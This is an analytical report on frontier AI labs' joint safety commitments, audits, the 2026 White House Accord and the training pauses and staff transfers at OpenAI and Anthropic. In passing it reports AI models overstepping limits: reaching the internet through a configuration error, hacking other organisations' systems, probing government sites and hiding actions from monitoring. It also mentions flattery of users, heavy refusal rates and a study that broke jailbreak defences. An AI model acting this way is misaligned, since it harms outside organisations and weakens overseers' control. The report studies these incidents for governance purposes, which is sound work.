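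The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. No other joint commitment comes as close to a promise to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, so two labs with equally dangerous models could reach opposite conclusions and both say they had kept the promise.

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, as well as Mistral, Samsung and IBM. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and took another six months to finish it.

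60% of the signatories, including every one at or near the frontier, kept the part of the promise that was easiest to check. This is a better result than the White House commitments had, probably because the companies had promised a specific document by a specific date, so journalists could see who had missed the deadline.

The promise seems to have had the most effect on companies behind the leaders. Anthropic had published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit, so these three would have had frameworks without it. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia published theirs around the deadline. The practice spread from one lab to most of the industry in about 18 months, which somewhat supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top.

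The quality of the frameworks was much less impressive. SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the 12 frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents are deadly. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies specified a level of capability at which they would pause development, although rivals would want to see that part most. SaferAI estimated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in the others' frameworks, which suggests that the companies could have learned more from one another.

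Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest American developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. An earlier voluntary promise had given legislators a practice that the industry already accepted. But a lab can rewrite the framework that the law requires it to follow. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Whether this was consistent with its promise in Seoul depends on which risks it considers intolerable, and no one was responsible for making that judgment.

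### Joint papers and tests

Researchers at rival labs have worked together for years, usually on papers. The most influential result came from OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. Their researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person compare pairs of short video clips about 900 times, which took less than an hour. They presented the method as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later applied it to language models, where it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and helped turn them into popular products. This joint safety research therefore probably sped up progress in capabilities as well.

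Two papers from 2025 are closer to pure safety work. In July, more than 40 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, asked developers to consider how training decisions affect people's ability to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Following that advice could mean rejecting a training method that makes a model more capable. In October, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Each paper took some of the researchers' time but did not commit their employers to anything.

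In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, the closest the labs have come to checking each other. *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety testing. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns about misuse, and that every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when a developer's conflicted with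 a user's. In a test of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions, which made them less likely to be wrong but less useful.

A rival lab is in some ways a good tester because it has the expertise, uses different tests, and has no reason to overlook flaws. Anthropic's finding that OpenAI's o3 was as well-behaved as Anthropic's own models is more convincing than the same claim from OpenAI would be. However, both labs tested only models already in public use, which kept the legal risk low but meant that the results came too late to affect a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 about three weeks before the labs published their findings, so the findings were already partly out of date.

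The exercise also depended on goodwill. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. An agreement that relied on rivals testing each other's models would need to protect that access from commercial disputes.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 4 August 2026, US officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House and agreed on a new voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller labs were unhappy about this. The framework can't reassure competitors that haven't seen it, and outsiders can't score companies on it the way Wang and colleagues did for the 2023 commitments.

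The next promise, a public one, came on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the signatories made no special promise about AI that surpasses people. The six industry signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

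Each company agreed to set up "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
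2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the teams and auditors and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer responded to four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and to incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Meta. It also improves on the 2023 commitments by covering models during training as well as before release. A lab that discovers dangerous behaviour halfway through training can still easily change how it trains the model.

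The Accord sets no penalties and names no enforcer. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". He also told reporters that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that turning the four layers into law might make sense later.

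The signatories began from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg had said something similar when he rejected a coordinated slowdown earlier that month, and he seems to have been the accord's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said he began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched it to Trump at the dinner and then wrote the draft. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

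The Accord includes a weaker version of the first step in the plan Amodei had published 17 days earlier, outside evaluators, and omits the second, a common limit on the pace of progress. It also contains none of the pacing tools that more than 1,200 lab employees had asked the government in July to support. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei signed anyway but called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. Basu summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

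If the most reluctant important company wrote the first draft of an agreement, it would probably look like this one. The advantage is that Meta signed, whereas limits on pace might have kept Meta and perhaps Nvidia from signing.

### The first deadlines

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC is a vice chair. The commitments in the table come from the White House's statement, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

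| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

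Dates make a promise easier to check, as they did for the Seoul frameworks, and journalists will know in January whether each company has named an auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors' work has no deadline, so a board committee that meets on 31 January may review compliance before its auditor has found anything. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor, but they only "will aim" to have the committee meet.

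Each company also chooses its own auditor, and the signatories did not specify the auditor's qualifications or which standard it should apply. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a giant loophole. Desai's company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the criticism is fair, because a lab that hires METR and a lab that hires a firm that only checks paperwork would both meet the deadline.

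The promise to form an internal team is just as open-ended. A team of 20 would be about 0.2% of OpenAI's staff. The company could also form the team from people who already worked on safety, in which case the Accord would not have moved anyone into safety research.

A company that ignored its promises would still run some risk. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers, which might include a lab that announced an audit and never had one. A lab may also not want to disappoint the government, which forced Anthropic to suspend two models in the summer under export controls. Neither threat would push a lab to do more than the minimum, which is all it has promised.

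### The kinds of coordination that happened

The record looks different for each of the four kinds of coordination. The right-hand column lists what no public joint commitment has included.

| Kind of coordination | What labs have done together | What they have not agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Exchanged information on threats and model copying | To tell one another before training or deploying a powerful model |
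| Common standards | Promised tests, published frameworks and agreed to audits | To use the same thresholds or accept a common judge |
| Limits on pace | Promised in Seoul to stop if they found a risk intolerable | To any shared limit, waiting period or date |
| Pooled or reallocated research | Paid into a small fund and written joint papers | To devote a share of staff, money or compute to safety |

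No joint commitment, from the Partnership on AI to the Accord, has fixed a share of effort for safety. The White House commitments mentioned safety research but gave no amount, the safety fund was tiny compared with the labs' budgets, and the Accord requires a team but sets no minimum size. Bengio, Hinton and others had publicly asked for a third of research budgets to go to safety. Governments could have asked for a share in 2023, 2024 or 2026, but each time they chose testing, reporting or auditing.

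Commitments to test models, publish frameworks and hire auditors are easier for labs to accept, because their capabilities researchers can carry on as before. As the race models would predict, the labs did most where cooperation helped each of them directly, as with model copying, and least where a lab that kept its word would lose ground to one that didn't.

The record so far is weak evidence on whether a mission to build AGI is an obstacle to joint commitments. OpenAI has the most explicit AGI mission of the three leading labs and scored best on the White House commitments, while Apple, which has no such mission, scored worst. But labs have not jointly committed to build AGI more slowly, except by promising to stop at a risk that each lab itself found intolerable, so the record doesn't show how a lab would choose between its mission and an agreement.

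The Accord's signatories could run that test without a new organisation, because they have already agreed to meet regularly and update their standards. They could start by having each company's auditor report the share of computing power the company uses for safety research, before anyone proposes a minimum. Zuckerberg would probably resist a minimum, but a reporting rule would not slow any company down, and it would give the companies a figure to negotiate over.

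## What single labs have moved to safety on their own

OpenAI and Anthropic both moved some effort into safety in 2026 without an agreement, and both stopped training some of their best models for a time. No frontier lab regularly publishes how much of its staff, budget or computing power goes to safety, so outsiders have to estimate it from research papers, announced transfers and occasional remarks. The Accord's auditors would have almost nothing to start from.

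### How much effort goes to safety

The easiest way to measure research effort is to count papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classed 1,178 of them, about 12%, as safety or reliability research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, had earlier put safety at about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022, but its total covered every branch of AI.

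A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or fewer than three a month for the three labs combined.

Counting a lab's papers probably overstates the share of its effort that goes to safety, because labs publish safety research more readily than capabilities research. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities work, to avoid speeding up the field. Suppose a lab has 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and each could write one paper a year. If the lab publishes every safety paper but only one in nine capabilities papers, half of its published papers are about safety, though only a tenth of its researchers work on it.

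OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives one of the few public figures for computing power used for safety. The company estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce outputs, and reinforcement learning involves a lot of it because the model makes many attempts at each task. If a lab used 40 of its 100 units of compute for monitored inference, monitoring would take another 8 units.

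Those 8 units go to monitoring models during training and testing, not to research into new safety methods. Spending on monitoring also rises automatically as a lab does more reinforcement learning, so a lab could double it just by doubling its capabilities work, without changing the balance between the two.

In its late-2025 review of eight AI developers, the Future of Life Institute looked for a limit on the probability that a developer would lose control of its AI or fail to align it. It found no such limit in any of their public plans. Labs have also not published how much they put into safety.

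### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, which aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it with a great deal of compute.

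The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, and OpenAI used another 900 that it acquired over the next four years, the team's 20 units would be 2% of the total. OpenAI also set no yearly amounts, so it could give the team very little at first and still keep the pledge.

The team did produce research. In December 2023 it reported an experiment in which a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4, to imitate people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. On language tasks, the GPT-4 model trained this way performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor.

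Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never come close to giving it 20%. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike's public remarks support their account.

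That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that departures had reduced the company's AGI safety staff from about 30 people to about 16.

While the team existed, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company was keeping its pledge. If OpenAI made the same promise in an agreement with other labs, the agreement would need a stated total, a yearly schedule and an auditor. Otherwise, the other labs would not find out that OpenAI had broken the promise until the researchers quit.

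### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training more than once in 2026.

| Lab | What it stopped | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, in the summer | The Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same incident, and signs that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities |
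| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks, in the summer | Two incidents involving its own models |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | From about 25 September to 1 October | A research model gained internet access |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI used its two-week summer pause to strengthen the barriers around its research systems, search them for weaknesses and monitor more of its training. It also introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause any activity that causes an urgent alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

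OpenAI also had to move a lot of its research onto more secure systems, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work, so for a while some safety researchers could run their experiments while others waited. This shifted computing power towards safety, although OpenAI did not say by how much, and the advantage would end once everyone had moved.

The pause in the biggest runs evidently did not stop the rest of the company's research. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, and that in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since at least January 2025. Some of those experiments may have been about safety, however, and a large training run can matter more than hundreds of small ones.

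OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain criticised the company for designating Astra as having critical cyber capabilities before updating its Preparedness Framework to specify safeguards for such a model. OpenAI chose its new safeguards as it went along, so outsiders had no earlier standard for judging its decision to resume.

The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional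 safeguards", and expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

Training resumed on 1 October, about six days later. In that time, OpenAI barred the models from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. The pause made OpenAI's systems more secure and had some benefit for others, but six days is too short for much research into why models try to get around restrictions.

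OpenAI later claimed, as Constantin reported, that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. Six days is less than 2% of a year, but the total loss could be larger, because idle computers are expensive and stricter security can slow research long after a pause ends. In August, OpenAI had written that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

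It is also uncertain how much safety OpenAI gained for what it gave up. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards it was using, but Reuters noted that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

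On 28 September, three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported Jain as saying that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want agents to be persistent, so OpenAI gave up some capability, at least temporarily, because of how the model behaved.

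### Anthropic's pause and its transfers of staff

Anthropic's summer pause lasted longer than OpenAI's September one, but outsiders learned of it only afterwards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Anthropic concluded that the model had kept believing it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet.

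In mid-August, Anthropic took a different public position from OpenAI, saying that labs would not need to pause their most capable models if they followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training, and Mills and Sabin pointed out the contrast in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pause lasted several weeks, so it was probably already under way when Anthropic made its mid-August statement.

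The two positions could be consistent, because Anthropic may not yet have had those safeguards in place. But a pause cannot reassure rivals or encourage them to pause too if they don't know about it.

Anthropic had also transferred about 150 product engineers to security since April, before the incidents. This added to its safety work, if security counts as safety, but the engineers came from product work, not capabilities research. An agreement that only counted safety staff would not show which of the two they had left.

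The steps Anthropic announced on 30 November affected capabilities research more directly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff out of reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. They include several senior leaders, and their new work is in alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

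If "dozens" means about 50, Anthropic had moved or was moving roughly 300 people in 2026, including the product engineers. That is about 5% of its roughly 5,600 employees that summer. The share of its capabilities researchers must be higher, since many employees work in sales or administration, but Anthropic has not published team sizes.

Anthropic also announced three restrictions on its models:

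- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable.
- It has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models.

Anthropic's six-week delay is large compared with the gaps between labs. Amodei noted that the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. A lab with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it in six weeks. Amodei said Anthropic might delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

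The transfers could matter more than the delay. If 100 people work on safety for six weeks and then return to their old teams, they contribute about 11 years of work, compared with 100 years if they stay for a year. Nolan reported that the first group had moved "indefinitely", which is encouraging but does not commit Anthropic to keeping them there.

The pause in releases probably does the least to slow capabilities research. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Parekh adds that it will last until Anthropic has better misuse classifiers. The public won't get new models during the pause, but Anthropic's own researchers can still use them to improve later models after the 14-day wait. On the assumptions used earlier, a lab would lose only 5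 to 19 research days a year to that wait.

According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. This is a sensible way to begin, because nobody has tried such a wait before and Anthropic may find it needs different rules. But it also means rivals cannot count on Anthropic's restraint lasting beyond January.

Anthropic's steps are at least easier to check than its summer pause was. Amodei wrote in the November essay that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check whether the transferred staff are really doing safety work and whether anyone uses a new model for capabilities research during the 14 days. Much of Anthropic's security work could already be counted. The company reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of which its models found, though this count doesn't show how serious the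 issues were.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

By early December 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have announced a training pause or a large transfer of staff comparable to those at OpenAI and Anthropic. All three have safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's includes a commitment to pause development or deployment if its safeguards cannot adequately manage a risk, according to the Future of Life Institute. In September 2025 the lab extended its framework to cover large-scale use of models inside the company. xAI's framework gives numerical thresholds for a few risks. The frameworks describe what the labs might do in an emergency but do not set how they divide their effort in normal times.

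Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Such growth moves the balance towards safety only if the rest of the lab grows more slowly. For example, a safety team that grew from 30 people to 41 while the capabilities teams grew from 600 to 900 would make up a smaller share of the lab than before.

Meta has moved effort away from safety at least once. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI, The Information reported. The team had worked mostly on problems such as bias, so we can infer little from its end about research on losing control of AI. But it does show that a company can undo a commitment of staff with one reorganisation.

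Meta is the more useful comparison for 2026 because it had its own incident. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test. Meta might have paused some training without telling anyone, as Anthropic did at first. If it didn't, an incident alone was not enough to make a lab slow down.

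### Why OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down

Both labs have cited their missions to justify their caution. OpenAI's August post announcing its pause described alignment research as "central to our mission". Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to make choices in line with its mission. In November he still considered halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

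Statements like these are easy to make, and the labs had other reasons to slow down. The most obvious is incidents, which explain why OpenAI paused when it did and why it started again as soon as it had fixed the flaws it knew about. Incidents explain Anthropic's November steps less well, since Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The summer's incidents may still have persuaded Anthropic's leaders that they needed more safety staff.

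Commercial incentives could also explain much of the same evidence. Semafor argued that "safety is the product", because OpenAI would not last long if it sold unreliable models. A business that gives an agent access to its email and customer records will not want one that breaks into other companies' systems. On this view, labs put effort into safety for the same reason carmakers put effort into brakes, and they need neither an agreement nor a special mission to do so.

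If commercial pressure were the only reason labs moved effort into safety, they would work mainly on problems that customers notice. Much of the effort that moved in 2026 fits this pattern, since it went into containment, monitoring and security. Customers would care less about whether a model might deceive its developers in two years. Commercial pressure is therefore weakest for the research that would matter most if AI became much more capable, and an agreement would add the most to that research.

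Fear of regulation probably played a part too. US lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, and by September they were pressing labs to slow down, according to Condon, though Trump told reporters that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Labs may have wanted to show that they could police themselves, but Amodei used Anthropic's November steps to argue for binding rules, saying they showed the company's belief in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would probably not do this, though one that expected regulation anyway might want to shape it.

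Anthropic's reputation had also suffered. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. On 19 November, when its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that it was limiting its own use of new models to build better ones and moving senior staff to safety. The timing suggests that the criticism had some effect, although Anthropic must have begun planning some of this earlier, since it had already moved the first few dozen people.

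Investors reacted well to the announcement, and Anthropic's shares rose by 7% or 8% when the market opened on 30 November. The week before the announcement, the shares had briefly fallen below their $83 offer price, even though the initial public offering had raised $81 billion, the most on record. The rise is useful mainly as evidence against the common assumption that shareholders will punish any lab that slows down. It is weak evidence of Amodei's motives, because he couldn't have been sure of the reaction in advance.

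One morning's trading isn't enough to answer that question. Some investors may have bought shares because of weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Others may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was unusually powerful. Investors would face a harder test if a rival released a better model during the six weeks and customers began to switch.

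The labs may also have influenced each other. A pseudonymous account presumed to belong to an OpenAI employee called the summer pauses a possible "success story" for the staff petition, which came out only weeks earlier. Nolan thought the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most concerned about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. That resembles Amodei's race to the top, but each company had also just had an incident, so it is impossible to tell whether either would have paused only because the other did.

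Critics wanted more than one-off decisions by single labs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, as arguing that keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

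These moves are weak as promises, because each lab chose when to stop, reported on its own actions, and decided for itself when it was safe to continue. But the pauses are evidence of what labs can do. Despite its AGI mission, OpenAI stopped its most advanced training twice without a staff revolt. Anthropic moved some of its senior capabilities researchers into safety less than two weeks after selling shares to the public.

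In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its safety work justifies a longer delay. That decision will be a better test than any of the 2026 pauses, because there may be no new incident pressing it to wait and competitors may still be training. If Anthropic waits longer and keeps the transferred staff where they are, incidents and good publicity will not easily explain the sacrifice.
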